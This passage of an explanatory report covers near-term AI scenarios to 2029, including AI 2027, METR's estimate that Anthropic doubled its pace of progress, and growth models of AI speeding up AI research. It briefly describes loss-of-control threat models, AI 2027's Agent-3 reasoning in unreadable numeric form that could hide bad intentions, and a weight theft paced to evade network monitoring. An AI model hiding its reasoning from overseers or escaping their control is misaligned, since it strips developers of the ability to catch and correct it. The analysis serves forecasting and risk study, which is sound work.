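# Near-term AI scenarios to 2029 and their risks to global stability

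## What the scenarios are and where AI stood in December 2026

AI scenarios are detailed stories about how artificial intelligence could develop and what companies, governments and armies might do in response. Those covering December 2026 to about 2029 differ mostly in speed. In some, AI systems take over most AI research and progress becomes very fast. In others, progress slows, companies and governments deliberately hold it back, or it takes much longer to change anything outside the laboratory.

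Many of the people who write these scenarios worry about global stability, which here means a low chance of war between major powers, of nuclear use, and of sudden failure of the states and infrastructure people depend on. This definition is narrow. If AI put millions of people out of work, that would count as a loss of global stability only if war, nuclear use or collapse followed.

### Scenarios and forecasts

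A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent story of how events could unfold, and it need not be the most likely one. A forecast assigns a probability, or a range with probabilities, to a defined event or date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents made numerical forecasts of a year of AI progress, which anyone could later compare with what happened.

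The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes AI overtaking human AI researchers in 2027 and has two endings, a race and a slowdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play out a crisis) and comments from more than 100 readers. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, developed its own AI scenarios in a similar way, drafting them in-house and getting structured feedback from a group of outside experts.

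Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, defended detailed scenarios on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to turn out true, but specific ones give people something to work through and dispute. A story with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true in full. So the fact that a scenario will probably not happen as written is only a weak criticism of it.

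The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, compared the scenario with events in mid-2026 and judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. In the same review, the group said its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. If governments do step in, slower progress than forecast will not show that the forecasts were wrong.

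### Why a scenario's year can come before the median

The title of *AI 2027* misled a lot of people. The most likely single year for an event (the mode) and the year by which the event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened (the median) can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 holds these invented views about some AI milestone:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
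|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 17% | 42% |
| 2029 | 13% | 55% |
| 2030 | 10% | 65% |
| Later or never | 35% | – |

The forecaster considers 2027 the most likely single year for arrival, but puts the median in 2029 and gives three-to-one odds against arrival by the end of 2027. Forecasts of AI milestones tend to be skewed this way because a milestone can arrive only a little earlier than expected but can arrive decades later.

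In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat longer. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians for AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began, but it moved during drafting. Scott Alexander, another co-author, wrote at launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the year because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely one and because changing it would have been annoying.

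Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a newer median or a model's output, which exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds. Their views did change, though. By the AI Futures Project's own record, Kokotajlo's median was 2050 in early 2020, 2027 in December 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. In November 2026 he wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors at an ever faster rate, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). These dates are one well-informed person's judgements, which can shift by years after a few months of news.

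### What drives progress

Compute, one of four inputs to a better AI model, is the arithmetic that chips perform to train it. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ operations and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, about 67 times as many. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same arithmetic, so researchers often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". Ten times the compute with a training method three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute. Data, which the model learns from, may be a weak point in the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland suspects that treating it separately would push the forecast dates somewhat later.

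The last input is research labour, which means designing experiments, writing code and deciding what to try next. Until recently only people supplied it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) now lists coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps, as an input alongside data, human labour and compute. AI has thus begun to supply some of the labour used to improve it, and most of the disagreement between fast and slow scenarios is about how much progress that labour can produce when the other inputs are scarce.

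### Two measures of capability

A single test can't track AI progress for long, because models soon score near 100 per cent and their results no longer show which is better. Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore combines 41 tests (benchmarks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch uses the results of models that took the same tests to estimate statistically how hard each test is, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the hard ones. The scale is arbitrary, like that of an IQ test, and Epoch set it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

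The AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 in mid-2026, rising by 15 points a year. That frontier was 11 points above GPT-5, a little over half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A known weakness of the index is that developers can train their models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) do this more aggressively.

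The other common measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve of the agent's success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

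A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. The horizon also doesn't cover every kind of two-hour job, because the tasks are tidy and self-contained. The human times come from people new to the problem, who are more like a freelancer on the first day than an employee who knows the code. METR also warns that its older set of tasks gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

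As a rule of thumb, a gain of 5 points on Epoch AI's index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At 15 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months, an eightfold increase over the year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same rate for METR's original chart. The match is reassuring but weak evidence, because both measures rely on similar tests.

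ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore far easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and appear as equal steps on the chart.

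The sharpest criticism is that performance on tidy tasks is a poor guide to performance in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculated that models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80 per cent success rate. Estimates from the index and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of that gap was expected, because experts doing familiar work can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained, which should worry anyone who converts an index score directly into months of automated research.

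### Where AI stood in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made the strongest models, and open-weight models trailed them by some months. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Epoch's index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. But performance was rising quickly. In October 2026, agents working alone at OpenAI completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

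Progress was uneven, which matters for the scenarios. METR's newest measurements, published on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Gains continued at an exponential rate on some work, Newsroom America reported, but judgement lagged. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because of how they are trained. Developers have models practise tasks and reward success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and hard when nobody knows for months whether a research idea was good.

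The public also sees only some of the most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* described three models that Anthropic was using internally but had not released when METR reported on the company on November 5, 2026. Their training runs had ended between July and October. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the internal models rule out steady progress with one jump, which would still be consistent with the public models alone. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

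### Who writes the scenarios

Forecasting groups produce most of the detailed scenarios. The AI Futures Project accepts donations and has staked its reputation on a scenario with specific dates, so it gains attention and standing if progress is fast. METR needs the companies' permission to look inside them, and Mother Jones reported that critics doubt its ability to act as a check on Anthropic for that reason. The magazine also described the field as a small world. For example, Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* and co-founded AI Digest, which ran the forecasting survey, and the AI Futures Project helped Epoch AI analyse the results. Agreement among these groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

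Companies have the best data and the most money at stake. A claim that AI is speeding up its own development can attract both investors and regulators, so it is hard to say whether a company would want to overstate or understate it. OpenAI argues that the law should make laboratories report such figures. Anthropic said that its redacted evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors.

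Government bodies write scenarios to plan for contingencies, as the US military does when it games out a war over Taiwan. They take the blame for threats they miss, but they also have budgets and policies to defend. Academics such as Fithian depend less on the scenarios being true, and can build a reputation by finding mistakes in them. But they mostly have to work with whatever the companies and METR choose to publish.

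### The argument for alarm

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones called the six-month date an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom think in terms of a few years. Their shared reasoning, extended to relations between states, has five premises, which together are meant to show that AI progress endangers global stability through racing, sabotage, war, cyberattack or loss of control.

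1. **AI will soon do most AI research.** Systems that already write code and watch over experiments will learn to choose the experiments too, until companies need few human researchers.
2. **Capabilities will then jump.** Better AI will do better research, which will produce better AI, and years of progress will fit into months.
3. **Rivals will see the jump as a threat to their survival.** A state that falls behind will expect the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else.
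4. **They cannot reassure or verify one another in time.** The leader has no credible way to promise that it will not exploit its future strength, and neither side can find out what the other is training before the moment to act has passed.
5. **Safety methods will lag.** Techniques for making AI systems do what their developers intend, and for catching them when they do not, will improve more slowly than the systems themselves, so that even the winner of a race could lose control of what it built.

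## How AI speeds up AI research

The argument for alarm starts from the premises that AI will soon do most AI research and that capabilities will then jump. Both depend on a feedback loop in which better AI helps researchers build still better AI. The statistician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". For decades nobody could measure it, because AI systems were no help with AI research. Now that they do help, the debate is about how much, and whether each round of improvement will come faster than the last.

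### The loop, step by step

At a company like Anthropic, the loop works roughly like this:

1. The company trains a model and gives it to its own staff, sometimes months before the public can use it.
2. Agents running on the model write code, set up experiments and analyse the results, so each researcher gets through more work.
3. The researchers find improvements sooner. Most of these get more ability out of the same training compute, through better training methods, better data or software that keeps the chips busier.
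4. The company uses the improvements to train the next model, which is better at helping with research.
5. The staff switch to the new model and start again.

AI can speed up AI research by making human researchers faster, even if it doesn't do most of the research itself. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly because the company had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before research was fully automated.

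Better models also speed up AI progress by bringing in revenue, which pays for more chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This feedback loop is slower because the chips and data centres have to be built first, whereas a better training method can go into the next model within weeks.

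### A simple growth model

Economists who study innovation often use an equation like this one:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much ability a developer gets from each unit of training compute. R is research input, the total effort that goes into finding improvements. The constant c just sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases with research input. If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it multiplies progress by only 1.41, because people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the progress from a given effort by 29 per cent.

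Until recently, R grew because companies hired people and bought chips, and that growth made up for ideas getting harder to find. If AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then depends on A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1, because the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and slows if λ/β is below 1.

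The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take, in months, if the first one took a year. The exponents are invented.

| Doubling | λ = 0.8, β = 0.4 (ratio 2) | λ = β (ratio 1) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.8 (ratio 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 |
| Third | 6.9 | 12 | 20.9 |
| Fourth | 5.2 | 12 | 27.6 |
| Fifth | 4.0 | 12 | 36.4 |

With a ratio of 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a little over four years. That can't happen, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. With a ratio of 0.5, progress never stops, but each doubling takes about a third longer than the one before.

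λ/β is hard to measure for AI software. Data exist for only a few years, and staff, chips and efficiency all grew together over that time, so it is difficult to tell which of them produced the gains.

### Experiment compute as a brake

The assumption that R rises in proportion to A is generous. Research takes experiments as well as ideas, and AI experiments need chips. Researchers have to test a new training method, usually on small models first and then on larger ones, because methods that work at small scale sometimes fail at large scale. AI agents might propose a hundred experiments in the time a person needs to propose one, but a company with enough chips for ten can run only ten at a time.

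If labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that R is the square root of their product, a hundredfold increase in labour on the same chips raises R only tenfold. In the fast column of the table, this limit would cancel the acceleration completely, so efficiency would keep doubling once a year.

Limited computing power could slow research more than the square-root formula implies. The formula lets a company replace chips with thinking without limit, but at some point researchers have learned all they can from their existing results and must wait for the next experiment to finish. On the other hand, companies keep buying chips, more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and good researchers waste fewer experiments than bad ones. The equation can't show which of these effects is stronger, so answering that requires evidence from inside a company.

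### What METR found at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

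Anthropic showed METR more than outsiders usually see of an AI company. METR's list of what it saw, quoted by thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute, spending on AI agents, and internal documents on what AI had contributed without human help. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews did not cover certain topics.

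METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, though METR acknowledged considerable disagreement within the team. The team was initially sceptical because it thought that, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, a clear acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some other input.

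The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic combines results from about 300 models on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. To detect a change of pace, the company fits two connected straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes. METR estimates that the slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, said the company made as much benchmark progress in one year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

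METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's highly uncertain guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

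METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress over the next 12 months and saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. This is the finding that bears most directly on the growth model, but METR had little confidence in it. Its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed information came in.

### How far to trust the figure

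METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration and its analysis of bottlenecks. The 80 per cent figure is therefore the judgement of a few well-informed people who were not free to explain it. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is reasonable, but without that evidence readers have to trust METR.

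There is no sign that METR simply repeated a company boast. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

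Bot Mutiny reported that METR's estimates of the speed-up from the index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which could exaggerate the change. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend would be the better guide to its real progress. Which explanation is right matters a lot, because a 40 per cent speed-up is much smaller than a doubling.

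A change of pace could also have one-time causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models appeared in late 2024, during the period that METR used as its baseline, so they can't easily explain a further doubling after October 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model Claude Mythos Preview, raised the possibility that Anthropic had simply trained an unusually large model and would later return to a slower pace. METR had better evidence on this than any outsider because it saw the compute figures, and it was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason.

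The index mostly covers tasks with answers that a computer can check, and METR was less sure how much faster Anthropic was improving at broader and vaguer work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI has automated in practice. It proposes also tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. But METR also noted that growth on AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

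Some acceleration is likely, and AI is probably a large part of the reason, but I would not treat "twice as fast" as a measurement based on this evidence.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra calculated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

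Suppose effective compute used to double four times a year, with chips and algorithms each supplying two doublings. To reach eight doublings a year with the same growth in chips, algorithms would have to supply six, three times as many as before. If algorithms had instead supplied two thirds of the original growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

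She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, as in the square-root formula above. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the gain, a factor of 4 to 9.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company moving twice as fast as before also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast. Its human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to help more each month to maintain the pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the labour uplift would be perhaps 10 times.

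Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Ten times the staff would produce less than a tenfold uplift, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day that passes outside.

Repeating the calculation with different starting figures shows how much the answer depends on METR's. The figures below assume that AI caused the whole speed-up and that algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of the earlier growth. They leave out the last step, about harder ideas.

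| Overall speed-up | Required speed-up in algorithms | Required labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

So METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 becomes about 2 to 25 for labour. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Cotra's 4 to 9 times would become about 3 to 5 if labour counted for two thirds of research input, and 8 to 27 if it counted for one third. The calculation also assumes that doubling the growth rate on Anthropic's index means doubling the growth rate of effective compute, which need not be true because the index's scale is arbitrary. The figure of 10 is very uncertain, as Cotra says. It is more certain that a modest gain for the company needs a large gain for its researchers, as long as experiments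 matter and chips are scarce.

### What researchers say about their own speed

Cotra finds some support in reports from Anthropic's employees. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express noted that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In March 2026, the median answer in a survey of 130 employees had been four times, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic thought the real figure was a bit lower.

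METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. It has good reason to be wary, since programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed in its early 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. In that trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, when it had actually increased it by 19 per cent.

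Those tools are long out of date. When METR (2026) repeated the exercise with the tools of late 2025, developers from the original group took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR suspected that the true gain was larger, because the experiment had missed developers and tasks for which AI may have helped most. Still, taking 18 per cent less time means working about 1.2 times as fast, which is far below 12 times. Models improved a lot over the following year, but a tenfold gain would not deserve much confidence until somebody had measured it.

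Arithmetic also makes the uplift of 12 hard to believe. If a tenth of a researcher's work, such as talking to colleagues or deciding what is worth doing, goes no faster with AI, the researcher can't finish the same work more than ten times as fast, even if the AI does everything else instantly. An uplift of 12 requires that part to be less than about 8 per cent. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a similar test to the earlier survey, asking whether Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, meetings included. It concludes that even a fourfold uplift was very unlikely.

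Code output gives a more objective figure, though it is one step further from research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, nevertheless argued that an eightfold rise implies a researcher uplift of more than two under all the standard economic models he tried, provided that the code is no worse or wordier than before. For example, if coding counts for a third of research output, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

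Kwa's figure of 2, Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 answer the same question at different dates in 2026, and none comes from a controlled measurement. The match between Cotra's figure and the polls carries little weight, because the calculation could easily have produced a 4 or a 20.

Anthropic's staff told METR that they were working faster mainly because AI assisted them, and less because of work AI did entirely on its own. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. As of October 2026, people were therefore still involved in all the most important stages of AI research, and the premise that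 AI will do most of this research was still a prediction.

### Will the loop speed up or fade?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questioned whether AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate. He argued that good ideas get harder to find, and that growth is constrained by physical limits on resources and by bottlenecks, since a process can't go faster than its slowest essential step. Exponential increases in computing power have also often produced only steady gains in performance, for instance at chess. Predictions of accelerating self-improvement therefore need strong evidence.

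Ideas do get harder to find as a field advances, but these diminishing returns have to be steep to stop the feedback loop. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over roughly the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold at a fairly steady rate. In the growth model, steady growth means that R^λ rises as fast as A^β, so an 18-fold rise in researchers (R) and a millionfold rise in transistors (A) give a λ/β of nearly 5. That is far above the level at which a feedback loop would accelerate, even though ideas got much harder to find. Returns to research may well diminish faster in AI software than in chips.

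Thorstad's point about steady gains depends on the choice of scale. While scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily, the length of tasks that AI can complete has risen exponentially. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence, if there is one. The risk to global stability depends on what the systems can do, such as find flaws in software or design weapons, and they can pass important thresholds in these abilities quite suddenly even while an index rises steadily.

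Bottlenecks are the more serious objection, and time may be one of them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the loop, rapidly approaches zero. Recent models borrowed from economics make such growth look easier to reach than it is. The fast column of the table above has this problem, because it needs each doubling to take less time than the last, with no lower limit.

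Growth could still be very fast even if the generation time had a lower limit. Suppose each generation always takes three months, but improves efficiency by twice the factor of the one before: first 2 times, then 4, then 8, then 16. After a year, efficiency would have risen 1,024-fold, compared with 16-fold if every generation had just doubled it. This growth is faster than any exponential, but efficiency stays finite on every date. Ord calls this kind of growth an important class that others have neglected.

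The training runs of Anthropic's three unreleased models ended roughly a month or two apart. The generation time, which is how long it takes for improved AI researchers to affect the next training run, was probably longer, because a company can start training one model before it has learned much from using the last. Shortening the generation time much further would require shorter training runs and experiments, which AI can't achieve just by thinking faster.

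Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, although he considers one credible, according to the summary of his interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He gave it on July 2, 2026, four months before METR published its findings. Other well-informed people had also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as thezvi noted. METR's evidence ought to move such forecasts towards faster progress, but it is evidence about the strength of the loop today, not about λ/β. A company could double its pace once, when good coding agents arrive, and then settle at the new speed or slow down again as ideas get harder to find.

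Cotra takes the opposite default, that faster research will bring better AI, which will speed up research further. A naive extrapolation from this gives superintelligence within a year. Her own calculation shows how much that would require. Fitting three years of progress at the old rate into six months would be a sixfold speed-up. Under the same assumptions as before, algorithms would have to improve 8.5 to 11 times as fast, and labour uplift would have to reach 70 to 120, even without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. People could then be left with only about one per cent of the work. The kind of assistance that METR saw in October 2026 can't produce such a speed-up. For years of progress to fit into months, AI would have to take over nearly all of the research, including the judgement about what to try, or companies would have to find ways to learn much more from each experiment.

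## The scenario in which AI overtakes human AI researchers in 2027

In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI takes over nearly all AI research between March and September 2027. A fictional American company called OpenBrain leads, other American companies are three to nine months behind, and the main Chinese rival is DeepCent.

Kokotajlo had written one earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It correctly predicted models that reason in steps, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which had not happened by April 2025, as Astral Codex Ten noted.

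### From coding assistant to superhuman researcher

OpenBrain trains its models mainly to help with AI research, because faster research will put the company further ahead. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster, so the company achieves in a week what would take a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 calls this a progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which by its estimate account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows no faster than before, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

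| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, the first of the story's four milestones. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as a system that would let the company use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 agents for every researcher it has, each doing coding work 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

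OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirtyfold. This only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because experiments still need time and chips, and Agent-3 is still weak at "research taste", the skill of deciding what to study and which experiments to run. OpenBrain therefore has thousands of copies practise on research problems together. It also lets the model use a lot of computing power on a problem, keeps the best answers, and trains a new version to reach them directly.

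In the scenario, losing the human researchers in June 2027 would still halve the pace of research. By September, Agent-4, the scenario's "superhuman AI researcher", is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human thinking speed. A "superintelligent AI researcher", vastly better than the best human researcher, follows in November, and superintelligence in December.

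The scenario allows for bottlenecks. Automating all the coding brings a fourfold gain, and most of the rise from there to 50 depends on AI acquiring research taste through practice. That is the most doubtful step, because it takes so long to tell good research ideas from bad ones. If taste stays hard to train, the scenario stalls in spring 2027, with AIs that program superbly but still need people to tell them what to work on.

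Agent-3 also reasons in a form people cannot read. Models in 2025 wrote out their reasoning as text, but Agent-3 passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which can carry more than a thousand times as much information. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate research still reason mostly in honest English, developers will notice bad intentions much more easily, and the scenario should be more optimistic.

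### The theft and the government's growing role

In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government. Officials are most interested in its hacking ability. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at once. Somebody suggests nationalising the company, but the President's advisers talk him out of it, and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract.

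China then steals the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it up, which fill about 2.5 terabytes. The attackers use an insider's administrator access to copy about 4 per cent of the file from each of 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in traffic, and finish in under two hours. An AI agent that monitors the network detects an odd transfer too late to stop the theft.

The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. They do little damage, because China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to a site beside a nuclear power plant and cut the site's outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. Even after the theft, DeepCent is two months behind in August and progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because China has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power and American companies have 70 per cent.

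The government gradually tightens its hold on OpenBrain. Military and intelligence staff join the security team after the theft. In May everyone working on the models needs a security clearance, and OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they might talk to outsiders. By August the government is wiretapping staff. It has a plan to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry. It has also asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack data centres in China.

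Chinese officials also discuss attacking, and some urge action against Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. Because China is behind, it also seeks an arms-control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail. In the scenario, a two-month lead is enough to make both governments plan for the use of force.

### The race and slowdown endings

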